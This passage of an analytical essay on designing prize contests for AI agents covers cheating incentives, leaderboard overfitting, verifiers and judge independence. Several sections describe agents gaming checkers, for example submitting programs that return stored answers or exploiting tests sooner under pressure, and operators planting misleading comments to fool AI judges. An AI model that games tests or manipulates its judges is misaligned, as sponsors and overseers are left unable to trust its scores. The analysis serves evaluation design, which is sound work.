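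With audits 20% of the time and a fine of $3,000, cheating is profitable at any prize spread above about $5,000. Doubling the spread alone from $4,000 to $8,000 therefore makes cheating profitable. If the fine doubles too, cheating stays unprofitable. With no fine, the sponsor has to audit more than about 35% of the time to deter cheating, whatever the spread.

The two approaches reach different conclusions about large prizes because they make different assumptions about manipulation. Qiu and colleagues assume that it takes effort, is open to everyone and yields less the more a contestant does it, so stronger incentives eventually push people toward better work. In the cheating models, cheating adds directly to the score and only the risk of a penalty deters it, so a larger prize can outweigh a fixed penalty. A contest for AI agents usually allows both kinds of manipulation. An operator can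 have an agent try 10,000 settings of a standard program, or can submit a program that returns stored answers. Raising the prize is safer once the sponsor has closed the easy exploits, or if penalties rise with it.

The models also differ on who manipulates. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the least able contestants do. *The Doping Threshold in Sport Contests* finds the opposite, that only athletes above a certain level of talent dope. One likely reason is that doping has drawbacks that only a real chance of winning can justify, whereas the weak contestants in Qiu and colleagues' model benefit from a better performance even if they win nothing. Stowe and Gilpatric find that a contestant who is behind has a strong incentive to cheat, but that the leader is more likely to cheat in some circumstances. So a sponsor shouldn't assume that an operator with a strong record is honest.

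The risk of cheating is also some reason to offer a second prize. *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* (Curry and Mongrain, 2009) found that second prizes reduce the monitoring a sponsor needs to deter cheating. A contestant who might come second honestly has more to lose by being disqualified for cheating. Giving a cheat's prize to the best honest contestant also helps.

### What a larger field adds

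As more contestants enter, each one's chance of winning falls, and with it the reason to work hard. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) argues that a sponsor can still benefit from many entrants, because it gets a more varied set of solutions and needs only one good one. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied about 9,660 software contests on the platform TopCoder and found that added competitors reduced effort but made an exceptional solution more likely. The gain from variety outweighed the loss of effort when the problem was uncertain, and the reverse held when it was fairly predictable.

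The tournament model with normally distributed luck can illustrate this trade-off. Suppose that luck means hitting on a good idea, so that it counts toward quality, and that the sponsor offers a single prize of $10,000. With *n* equal contestants, one more point of effort raises a contestant's chance of winning by

*M*ₙ/(*n* · *σ*)

where *M*ₙ is the expected highest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. This highest draw is about 0.56 for two contestants, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. With *σ* at 28 points and the same cost of effort as in the two-contestant example, each of two contestants again puts in 20 points of effort, but each of 100 puts in fewer than two. The best entry still improves from about 36 points to 73, because the luckiest of 100 ideas is much better than the luckier of two.

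Computing costs also fall, from $1,000 for each of two contestants to about $8 for each of 100. If *σ* is only 20 points, the best entry improves much less, from about 40 points to 53. That matches the direction of the TopCoder findings. But the whole gain depends on the entries being independent and on the best entry getting the top score.

### One exploit in a large field

Suppose that each entrant has a 5% chance of finding an exploit that gives it the top score. If 100 entrants search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

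1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

so the winner is almost certainly a manipulator, even though about 95 of the 100 entries are honest. The average entry is as trustworthy as it would be in a field of two, but the contest selects the highest score, and that is where the manipulated entries are.

The table combines this risk with the earlier calculation. Its last column assumes that a manipulated winner is worth nothing to the sponsor.

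| Entrants | Effort of each | Quality of best honest entry | Chance that nobody finds the exploit | Expected quality of winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 36 | 90% | 32 |
| 4 | 18 | 47 | 81% | 39 |
| 10 | 11 | 54 | 60% | 33 |
| 100 | 2 | 73 | 0.6% | 0.4 |

With these numbers, four entrants is best for the sponsor. If the chance of finding the exploit is 1% rather than 5%, the best number rises to about a dozen. Honest contestants who expect a rival to have an exploit would work even less, but the table doesn't include this effect.

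Even at 0.8% per entrant, the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table, the chance of at least one cheat among 100 independent entrants is 55%. To keep that chance below 10%, the rate would have to be below about one in 950. Checks that catch 90% of manipulated entries would reduce the original 5% rate to 0.5%, which still leaves a 39% chance that at least one gets through.

The calculation changes if the agents share an underlying model. Suppose one contest in ten contains a loophole, and each agent finds it half the time when it exists. Each agent's overall chance of finding a loophole is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 100 agents finds one is now only about 10%, because the other nine contests have none. When a loophole does exist, however, about 50 of the 100 entries are manipulated instead of five.

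A sponsor who inspects entries from the top score downward would need to inspect about six on average to reach an honest one in the independent case, and about 51 in a contest with the loophole. Shared models also reduce the benefit of a large field, because 100 entries built on the same model may contain only a few different ideas.

### Limiting the field

The simplest remedy is to admit fewer entrants. If exploits are independent across entrants, a lottery that admits ten out of 100 cuts the chance of at least one exploit from 99.4% to 40%, but the best honest entry is about 18 points worse. The limit has to apply to operators rather than accounts, or one operator can take several places.

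Research on contests in which no one cheats gives mixed advice about limiting the number of entrants. Moldovanu and Sela cite two studies of research contests, by Taylor and by Fullerton and McAfee, in which it is best to admit fewer entrants than would choose to enter. They also note that restricting numbers never helps in a single-prize contest like theirs, where equally placed contestants know only their own abilities. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) adds a reason to keep fields small: large rewards and long odds encourage contestants, especially weaker ones, to take risks, which makes it harder to select the best. Searching for an exploit is one such risk for an operator who would otherwise lose.

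Disqualification also deters less when each entrant is unlikely to win. An honest entrant in a field of 100 has expected winnings of $100 from a $10,000 prize, so it loses very little if disqualified. Wu and Bayer report that Ryvkin (2013) found that penalties beyond expulsion are crucial in large contests with doping.

An entry fee also reduces the number of entrants, and the US contest to set a standard for high-definition television charged $200,000. But a fee can deter honest entrants more than cheats. If the fee is $500, an honest entrant who expects to win $100 on average stays away. An operator who already has a working exploit, and would on average split the prize equally with four others like it, expects to win $2,000 and pays the fee.

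A qualifying round can make things worse if it uses the same checker as the final. If about five of 100 independent entrants find an exploit in the checker, they take the top five places. When the top ten go through, about half the finalists are manipulators, compared with about 5% if finalists were chosen at random. Using a different checker for the final removes their advantage, but they still hold half the places. A qualifying round is more useful when it leaves few enough entries for the sponsor to read closely. The sponsor can then remove the manipulated entries and replace them with the next ones on the list before the final begins.

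## Scoring entries with leaderboards and hidden tests

Many contests score every submission and show the results on a public leaderboard. Kaggle, for example, keeps the answers to its test data secret and returns a score for each set of predictions. Each score reveals a little about those answers, so a contestant who submits often enough can climb the leaderboard without having a better program.

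### The luckiest of many entries

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 questions, and a program would get 70% of questions like these right in the long run. Its score on this test depends partly on luck, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. If an operator submits ten different programs of this quality, and their scores vary independently, the best score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above 70%.

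| Equally good entries | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 70.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 72.2% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 74.7% |

Luck here only means that a program happened to suit the questions, whereas in the earlier example of a large field it meant hitting on a good idea that the sponsor could use. The gain from luck is smaller when the programs are similar, because they get the same questions right. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the gain. In their poker matches, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reduced luck's effect by having each pair of models play 20,000 hands and by dealing every sequence of cards twice, with the seats swapped.

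A sponsor can also remove this gain by scoring the chosen entry again on new questions, where its score should fall back to 70%. Some contests for agents skip this step. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, had AI agents write game-playing programs, allowed each agent 16 full evaluations and counted the best score. If the 16 programs were equally good, luck alone would raise the counted score by 1.77 standard deviations.

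The programs did differ in quality, though. In one game, an agent took its program from rank 41 to rank 2, trying and dropping revisions that ranked 46th and 43rd along the way. Because its best result counted, the agent could experiment without losing a good program. A sponsor can keep this benefit by letting agents use one test to choose their best entry and paying for that entry's result on a different test.

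### Learning from the scores

A contestant can also use each score to design the next entry. If changing a few answers raises the score, the new answers are probably better than the old ones. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyzes the extreme case of a contestant who ignores the problem and works only from the scores of random guesses. After *k* submissions on a test with *n* questions, such a contestant can appear to beat chance by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*). In a simulation in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015), a contestant using this approach on a 1,000-question test went from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, though it would still get only half of any new questions right.

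If the contestant had to choose all *k* entries before seeing any scores, the largest error would grow only with √(log *k*/*n*). Going from ten entries to 1,000 would multiply the error by about 1.7. When the contestant can learn from the scores, the same increase can multiply it by ten.

Kaggle protects its prizes by splitting the test. One part produces the leaderboard, and the other decides the final ranking after submissions close. In an experiment by Blum and Hardt, where 4,000 of 12,000 answers determined the leaderboard, a contestant appeared to do well on those 4,000, but its answers to the other 8,000 were still random. The split doesn't make the leaderboard accurate, and Zheng points out that an inflated leaderboard tempts inexperienced contestants to chase its scores too.

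### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a way to keep the leaderboard itself accurate. Their algorithm, the Ladder, shows a new score only when it is clearly better than the contestant's previous best:

1. The sponsor chooses a step size, *η*, such as one percentage point. Each contestant starts without a displayed score.
2. When an entry arrives, the program calculates its error rate on the hidden test.
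3. If the error rate is lower than the contestant's displayed best by more than *η*, the program rounds it to the nearest multiple of *η* and displays it.
4. Otherwise, the program displays the old best again.

If a leaderboard shows an error rate of 30% and uses a step of one percentage point, an entry with an error rate of 29.5% leaves the display unchanged, but one with 28.4% changes it to 28%.

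An error rate can fall by a full point at most about 100 times, so nearly all submissions get the same response, that nothing has improved. This leaves a contestant little to learn from. Blum and Hardt proved that with a well-chosen step the displayed best is very likely to stay within a distance of the true best that grows in proportion to

(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

The number of submissions, *k*, has little effect on the error because it appears only inside the logarithm. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of (log *k*/*n*)^(1/2).

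The guarantee requires a large test. Zheng's rule of thumb is that a step of ten percentage points requires about 1,000 questions and a step of one point requires about a million. Few agent contests could supply that many tasks. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the step automatically with a significance test. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, it moved entries in the top ten by at most two places compared with Kaggle's own ranking. But Zheng found that a contestant can still game this version.

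Extra accounts also weaken the Ladder. If one contestant holds *M* accounts, Zheng's error bound grows with the cube root of *M*, so eight accounts double it. A contestant who opens a new account for every submission learns as much as they would from an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team. This method doesn't depend on who owns an account.

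The Ladder also can't detect an entry that fools the checker. It would have counted the matrix program that returned a cached result as a large improvement.

### Thirty accounts at ImageNet

The best-known case of extra accounts comes from the ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognizing what photographs show. The organizers allowed two submissions a week to the test server. According to ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48 submissions in that time. In March the team submitted more than 40 times in five days.

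Baidu had reported a record error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to The Register (2015). On a test of 100,000 images, an error rate near 4.6% has a standard deviation of about 0.07 points. The luckiest of 200 independent and equally good entries would therefore score about 0.18 points better than its true error rate, most of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. Baidu's entries were probably similar to one another, so luck should have added less than that.

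The organizers said the advantage from choosing among similar entries was small but potentially significant, and that the extra scores could also have guided the team's further research. They told the team that its results weren't directly comparable with others' and asked it not to submit for 12 months. The team apologized for what it called a mistake. The human team took more than five months to make 200 submissions, but an agent submitting in a loop could make that many much faster.

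### Private tests in Chatbot Arena

A contestant doesn't need extra accounts if the organizer allows several private tries. Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by the votes of users, who compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt. The reward is publicity, which is very important to companies that sell models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none.

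Singh and colleagues measured the effect by entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed the findings and correctly pointed out that the two identical entries' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary statistical noise. But a company that can publish the higher score and withhold the lower one benefits from that noise.

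The two sides also disagree about how much testing several versions raises a score. Singh and colleagues' simulations give inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The identical entries had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical versions would initially score about 21 points too high, and new votes would then reduce the error.

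Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard. LMArena denies favoring large companies and says that its policy, public since March 2024, lets any company test as many versions as capacity allows.

Private tests also give companies more of users' prompts. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one version to testing three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they trained models on Arena data and raised the win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this test has a fixed set of 500 prompts and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

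Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to a few private versions at a time, such as three. The platform, now called Arena, has adopted neither rule. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions and receive the results privately. If a company releases a tested model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

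The new votes remove most of the luck, but not the advantage of having seen more prompts. A company that wants a score before general release must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. In April 2025, Arena had complained that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### What a leaderboard does to effort

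Because of these problems, a sponsor might prefer to hide scores until the end. But a leaderboard also affects how hard contestants work. Some see that they need to do more, while others see that they are far behind and give up.

*Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2021) studied 57 Kaggle contests, which averaged about $30,000 in prize money and nearly 900 teams. All 57 had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall fitted a model of how contestants decide whether to continue and used it to predict what would happen without a leaderboard. They estimate that a leaderboard increases submissions by 21%, mostly from the strongest contestants, and raises the best score by 1.7%. It helps most when submissions are expensive relative to the prize and when the strongest contestants' scores vary widely.

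Lemus and Marshall then ran 44 Kaggle contests among students and randomly gave half of them a leaderboard. The leaderboard again increased both the number of submissions and the best score. But Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2019) found, in theory and in a laboratory experiment, that a leaderboard lowered both effort and the quality of the results in contests with a fixed end date. The effect probably depends on the contest, but the Kaggle contests are closer to how sponsors use leaderboards.

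All this evidence is about people, so it may apply to operators but not to the agents they run. Operators who can see a score can also pressure their agents to raise it, and in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents under such pressure exploited the test sooner.

In the 57 Kaggle contests, public and private scores had a correlation of 0.99, so leaderboards didn't mislead people much overall. The scores may not agree as closely when agents submit far more often than people did.

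Sponsors can also pay for progress during a contest. Lemus and Marshall (2023), in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, found that prizes that depend on how a contest unfolds can significantly improve results. ARC Prize announced a first mid-contest award of $37,500 for open-source agents that play unfamiliar games in *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026). If a sponsor bases such awards on the leaderboard, however, entrants who manipulate it can win money long before the final test.

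### EinsteinArena, where agents can read the checker

For some problems, a sponsor can publish the whole test. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a competition among agents on unsolved mathematical problems, which researchers at Together AI and Stanford opened in March 2026. Each problem has a leaderboard, a discussion forum and a verifier, which is a program that checks and scores solutions. Agents can download the best solutions so far and the verifier, which they can run on their own computers as often as they like.

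EinsteinArena's leaderboard lists only each agent's best solution. To take first place, an agent must beat the leader by a minimum amount, which the organizers set for each problem. This threshold prevents an agent from taking first place with a trivial change to the leader's solution, or because two computers round numbers differently. It also denies first place to real improvements that are smaller than the minimum. The Ladder uses a similar step to hide information about the test, but EinsteinArena has no hidden answers to protect.

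To register, an agent has to solve a small proof-of-work puzzle. The server sends a random value, and the agent searches for a number that, combined with it, produces a hash starting with a required number of zero bits. Each additional zero bit doubles the expected work, so 20 of them take about a million attempts. This deters someone who wants thousands of accounts more than someone who wants ten. Each agent can list only one solution, but operators don't have to identify themselves, so one operator can list several solutions by registering several agents. With an exact verifier, extra accounts don't give an operator more chances at a lucky score. They would matter more if the sponsor paid for second and third place.

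By May 2026, agents had improved on the best known results for 11 of the 15 problems. Some gains were substantial, while one changed only the seventh decimal place. The most notable gain was for the kissing number, the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 593 spheres until agents in the open competition found one with 594. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the method, reaching 604.

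Several agents contributed to the 594-sphere arrangement. The verifier added up all the overlaps, so an arrangement was valid only if the total was exactly zero. Agents made small improvements to one arrangement until its total was about 0.156. Another agent found a different arrangement with a total of 0.0119, and others refined it. An agent called KawaiiCorgi then optimized an easier formula instead of the official score, which reduced the error to about 10⁻⁵⁰. It noticed that many of the numbers describing the arrangement were close to whole numbers, rounded them and obtained a valid solution.

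An arrangement with tiny overlaps is useless as a proof, but a computer working with ordinary precision may round the overlaps to zero. The organizers therefore had to raise the verifier's precision to 80 digits after the problem opened. They also audit verifiers by hand and repair them when agents' submissions expose faults. Publishing the verifiers' code makes faults easier for both honest agents and manipulators to find.

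Bianchi and colleagues worry that a leaderboard may lead agents to chase quick gains instead of pursuing promising ideas that take longer to raise their scores. They also see a tension between competing and sharing, because the agents that discussed the kissing number were helping their rivals. The 594-sphere result shows that agents can still share in such a contest, but we can't tell from it how they would behave with a large cash prize for first place.

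### When publishing the test works

A public verifier works for the kissing number because it checks exactly what the sponsor wants. Any arrangement of 594 spheres that touch the central sphere without overlapping proves the result, however the agent found it. Such an arrangement is hard to find but quick to check. If the verifier is correct, an agent can only satisfy it by solving the problem. Not every check in EinsteinArena is this direct. The verifier for one problem draws ten million samples.

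For open-ended work, a test covers only part of what the sponsor wants. A sponsor who needs a program that sorts any file can test it on 100 files. If those files are public, a program that just stores the 100 results gets a perfect score. For an essay or a design, a person or an AI model judges the entry, which can appeal to the judge without being good. Sponsors of such contests have to keep at least some of the test hidden, or use questions that have no answers yet, as forecasting contests do.

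### Fixing the entries before the test exists

A test that doesn't exist yet can't leak. In December 2024 Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, offered $1 million to the first open-source AI to score 90% on a new version of SWE-bench (Konwinski, 2024, *konwinski prize*). SWE-bench tests whether AI systems can fix real problems that users have reported in software projects on GitHub. Its problems are public, so a model's training data may include the solutions. Konwinski wanted to measure how well AI could program when it couldn't cheat.

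The first round of the K Prize had 616 teams, and organizers began collecting problems for the test only after entries closed, according to Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*. They used problems reported after the 12 March 2025 deadline. Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* reports that the winner solved 7.5% of them and received $50,000. At the time, the best scores on SWE-bench were 75% on its easier version and 34% on its harder one.

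The gap doesn't show how much leaked answers raised the SWE-bench scores. In *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*, Konwinski wasn't sure whether the gap came from leaked answers or from the difficulty of collecting new problems. The prize was also meant to encourage small models, according to Semafor's *databricks co founder offers 1 million prize to solve ai coding problems*, so the entrants weren't the strongest AI systems of 2025.

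This design stops contestants from memorizing answers, but contestants have to wait months for a result, and each round needs a new test. The design also can't stop an entry from exploiting a flaw in how the checker runs programs if the checker works the same way every time.

Other contests prepare the test in advance and hide entire scenarios from contestants. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes a 2024 contest for agents that had to cooperate with others in simulated social settings, such as haggling or agreeing on a pub. Contestants wrote the code that directed a language model and could practice on public scenarios and see their scores. The organizers then ranked the agents on new scenarios, and the top five played one another to decide the winner.

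Some test games placed one agent among unfamiliar partners, while others placed a few unfamiliar partners among copies of the agent. Learning to exploit one partner's habits would therefore help an agent little in the final. Some agents did moderately well in negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. Contestants knew that the scoring would reward cooperation, but the organizers wanted them to prepare for that.

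ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* (2025) also reserved whole games for the final ranking and judged only each team's latest submission, so no team could pick the luckiest of several final scores. The organizers published the reserved games after submissions closed, so a later contest would need new ones.

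## Judges with no stake in the result

Human and AI judges of open-ended work, such as essays or designs, should be independent of the sponsor's money and of the contestants. On a panel, the judges' errors should also be independent of one another, or the panel is little better than a single judge.

### The sponsor's money

Suppose a sponsor pays $100 for each point that its own staff award, and ten contestants each deserve 60 points. The sponsor owes $60,000. If the staff mark every entry down by five points, the sponsor saves $5,000, and no contestant can prove that the marks are wrong. The economist James Malcomson raised this objection to pay by output in 1984. *Delegating performance evaluation* (Letina, Liu and Netzer, 2020) summarizes his argument that the employer would always claim afterwards that the work was poor. Contestants who expect this have little reason to work hard.

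A fixed prize total solves the problem, because a sponsor who has to pay $10,000 to somebody saves nothing by giving low marks. MacLeod (2003) considers paying a third party as another way to keep the employer's spending constant. In a contest, the third party could be a charity that receives any prize money the judges don't award. But if the rules let the sponsor keep the prize when no entry is good enough, the sponsor can again save money by marking harshly.

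Letina and colleagues study a sponsor who can't judge the work and relies on a reviewer who can. The reviewer cares about the sponsor's payoff and also about the contestants, so the reviewer's own payoff is

sponsor's payoff + *θ* · (sum of the contestants' payoffs)

A reviewer with a high *θ* is lenient and wants to reward everyone, while one with a negative *θ* wants the contestants to do badly. The sponsor doesn't know *θ*. If it did, it could sometimes design payments that made that reviewer report honestly, but even slight uncertainty about *θ* makes such a scheme fail. If the total payment depends on the report, a reviewer who cares enough about the contestants will exaggerate their performance, and one who cares mostly about the sponsor will understate it. Only a total that doesn't depend on the reported performance removes both temptations.

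The reviewer can also reward contestants equally for unequal work. Suppose two contestants value each extra dollar less than the one before. A kind reviewer with $10,000 to divide will give them $5,000 each, even if one of them did nothing. The sponsor must therefore fix the individual prizes as well as the total, so that the reviewer decides only who gets which prize. Letina and colleagues proved that no other kind of contract does better in their model.

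When contestants dislike risk, the best set of prizes again gives the same amount to everyone except the last. With ten contestants and $9,000, nine get $1,000 and one gets nothing. If all ten did the work the sponsor wanted, the reviewer has to pick the loser at random. One contestant has to lose because a reviewer who could reward all ten might do so whether or not they had worked. But contestants who do the work then face a one in ten chance of getting nothing, so the sponsor can't ask for quite as much effort.

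A sponsor who needs only the best entry can keep a single prize, which is also a fixed total.

Fixing the total prize money doesn't stop a judge from favoring one entrant, since the sponsor pays the same amount whoever wins. Letina and colleagues suggest hiding which contestant did which work. Even without that, a fixed set of prizes limits the damage, because a favorite can't get more than the top prize. Favoritism can gain a contestant at most $1,000 if there are nine prizes of $1,000, but up to $10,000 if there is a single prize of that amount.

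An AI judge receives no salary, but the sponsor chooses the model and writes its instructions. A sponsor who pays by score can reduce payouts by telling the model to mark strictly, just as it could by pressuring staff who serve as judges.

### Harrison's watch and the longitude reward

The British reward for finding longitude at sea had no fixed total, and one of its judges had backed a competing method. An Act of 1714 offered up to £20,000 to the inventor of a method that could determine a ship's longitude within set limits on a voyage to the West Indies. John Harrison, a self-taught clockmaker, built a watch now called H4. The watch keeps the time at home, so a navigator can find longitude by comparing it with local time from the Sun, counting one degree for every four minutes of difference.

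According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, Harrison's watch H4 met the Act's strictest limits on a voyage to Barbados in 1764. The Board of Longitude, which administered the reward, then recommended paying him £10,000 once he had explained how the watch worked. He would get the rest, less earlier payments, when other makers could produce similar watches. Parliament made these conditions law in 1765. Harrison thought he had already earned the full reward and that the Board had changed the rules.

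In 1766 the Board sent the watch to the Royal Observatory for ten months of tests under Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal. Maskelyne had published a guide in 1763 to the rival method, which uses the Moon's position, according to MacTutor's *Nevil Maskelyne*. He concluded that the watch couldn't be trusted to keep longitude within half a degree for more than two weeks.

Maskelyne described his precautions in *Papers of Nevil Maskelyne*. The watch, H4, sat in a box with two locks. The Observatory held the keys to one, and officers from Greenwich Hospital held the keys to the other. An officer came every day to watch someone wind H4 and compare it with the Observatory's clock, and both sides signed a certificate.

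Harrison, in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*, replied in 1767 that these precautions guarded the wrong thing. Some of the officers were so frail that they could barely climb the hill, and he said they sat down until Maskelyne had finished. More importantly, nobody checked the clock. Maskelyne kept its key himself, and a change to the clock would look like an error in the watch. Harrison complained that the trial put the result "in the absolute Power of a single Person", who had a strong interest in the competing method.

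Harrison also objected to the calculation. H4 gained about 17 seconds a day, which adds up to nearly 12 minutes in six weeks, or three degrees of longitude. A steady gain does no harm if the navigator knows the rate and subtracts it, and Harrison was right that Maskelyne should have established the rate before the test began. But Harrison calculated his own rate from the same six weeks he was correcting, so the error at the end of that period had to be zero. He also left out the weeks of severe frost. Each man had chosen a method that favored his own side, and a rule agreed beforehand would have prevented this.

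None of this proves that Maskelyne cheated. He sat on the Board because of his office, and Royal Museums Greenwich (2011) argues that the popular story of a villain who wanted the prize for himself is wrong about the reward and about how hard the watch was to copy. Maskelyne explained in *National Maritime Museum Manuscripts* that he began an answer to Harrison but dropped it because he thought such abuse needed no refutation. But because he controlled the clock, even an honest result couldn't settle the argument. Parliament eventually paid Harrison generously, though not everything he felt he was owed.

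### National bias and anonymous judges

In some sports, judges and athletes represent countries, so a judge's likely favorite is easy to identify. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) compares ski jumping and figure skating, two sports in which judges favor athletes from their own countries. In ski jumping, the other judges partly compensate for a colleague's bias, while in figure skating they appear to trade votes.

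Zitzewitz links this difference to who appoints the judges. The international ski federation chooses ski jumping judges centrally, and biased judges are less likely to reach the Olympics. In figure skating, national federations choose the judges. They have little reason to replace a judge who helps them win medals, and biased judges are more likely to be sent to the Olympics.

After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which mark, so that judges couldn't prove they had kept their side of a deal. But outsiders could no longer identify biased judges, and Zitzewitz found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew slightly after the reform. The union returned to named marks before the 2016–17 season.

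Dropping the highest and lowest marks seems to work better. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks in a channel of snow. Before the 2018/19 season, each run's result was the average of five judges' scores. From that season on, six or occasionally seven judges scored each run, and the highest and lowest scores didn't count.

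| Average extra points from a compatriot judge | All scores count | Highest and lowest dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| Women | 0.58 | 0.21 |

After controlling for differences between judges and between runs, Krumer and colleagues found a significant bias before the change and mostly none after it. So trimming not only removed biased scores from the average but also led the judges to give fairer ones. One likely reason is embarrassment, since the published results cross out the dropped scores next to each judge's number. A year later, the sport also introduced an automatic alert for unusual gaps between scores, which may have helped, although the spread of scores didn't shrink.

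Trimming the highest and lowest scores reduces the effect of a biased score but doesn't remove it. Suppose five judges give 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82, and a sixth gives 90 instead of an honest 80. Without trimming, the average rises from 80 to 81.7. With trimming, the 90 is dropped, but the 82 is now counted, so the average still rises to 80.5. The method also depends on a rule that all judges on a panel come from different countries. If four of the six shared a favorite, trimming could remove a fair score and leave most of the biased ones.

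### Grading the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each reported 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The choice of grader mattered because one point less would have meant silver.

Google DeepMind had the Olympiad's own coordinators grade its answers by the standards they used for students. OpenAI recruited three former medalists, who graded each proof independently and had to agree on the score. The medalists had the necessary expertise, but OpenAI had chosen them to grade its own model. OpenAI also published the proofs, so any mathematician could check them.

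Publishing the proofs made up for much of the judges' lack of independence, because an expert can check a proof line by line. Publication would help less with an essay or a design, where two competent readers can disagree without either having made a mistake. Official grading makes more work for the organizers, who must find time to grade entries from companies as well as students.

### When judges make the same mistakes

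A panel is useful because one judge's error can cancel another's. Suppose each judge's error has variance *σ*², and the errors of any two judges have correlation *ρ*. The average of *n* judges then has an error variance of

*σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first doesn't. With *ρ* = 0.6 and five judges, the variance is 0.68*σ*², about the same as with 1.5 independent judges. Adding more judges can't make the panel equivalent to more than 1.7 independent judges.

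| Judges on the panel | Worth if *ρ* = 0 | Worth if *ρ* = 0.2 | Worth if *ρ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

Running the same AI model five times is cheap, but it mostly removes random variation between runs and leaves any misunderstanding built into the model. Using models from different companies should lower *ρ*, though perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. The errors are therefore far from independent, although the 60% isn't the *ρ* in the formula. The more accurate models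 had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Similarity between a judge and a contestant causes a different problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Both studies used older models, so the size of these effects may have changed. An operator who knows which model will judge a contest can still enter the same model and hope for a higher score. In the two-contestant tournament described earlier, a ten-point bonus for a familiar style would raise an entrant's chance of winning from 50% to about 60%.

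Shared errors also help anyone who tries to manipulate the judges. Suppose a misleading comment in a program fools a judge 30% of the time. If five judges err independently and the majority decides, the comment succeeds about 16% of the time. If the judges are copies that always react alike, it still succeeds 30% of the time, and the sponsor has paid for four useless extra readings. An operator with access to the same model can also test comments privately until one works, and that comment will probably fool all five copies.

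### How agents behave in front of a judge

A judge who comments during a contest also affects what contestants produce. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had AI models discuss a task over several rounds, with each model able to read everything so far. They ran an ordinary debate and a competitive version, in which they told the models that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. The main group was Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, all now superseded. A larger group had ten models.

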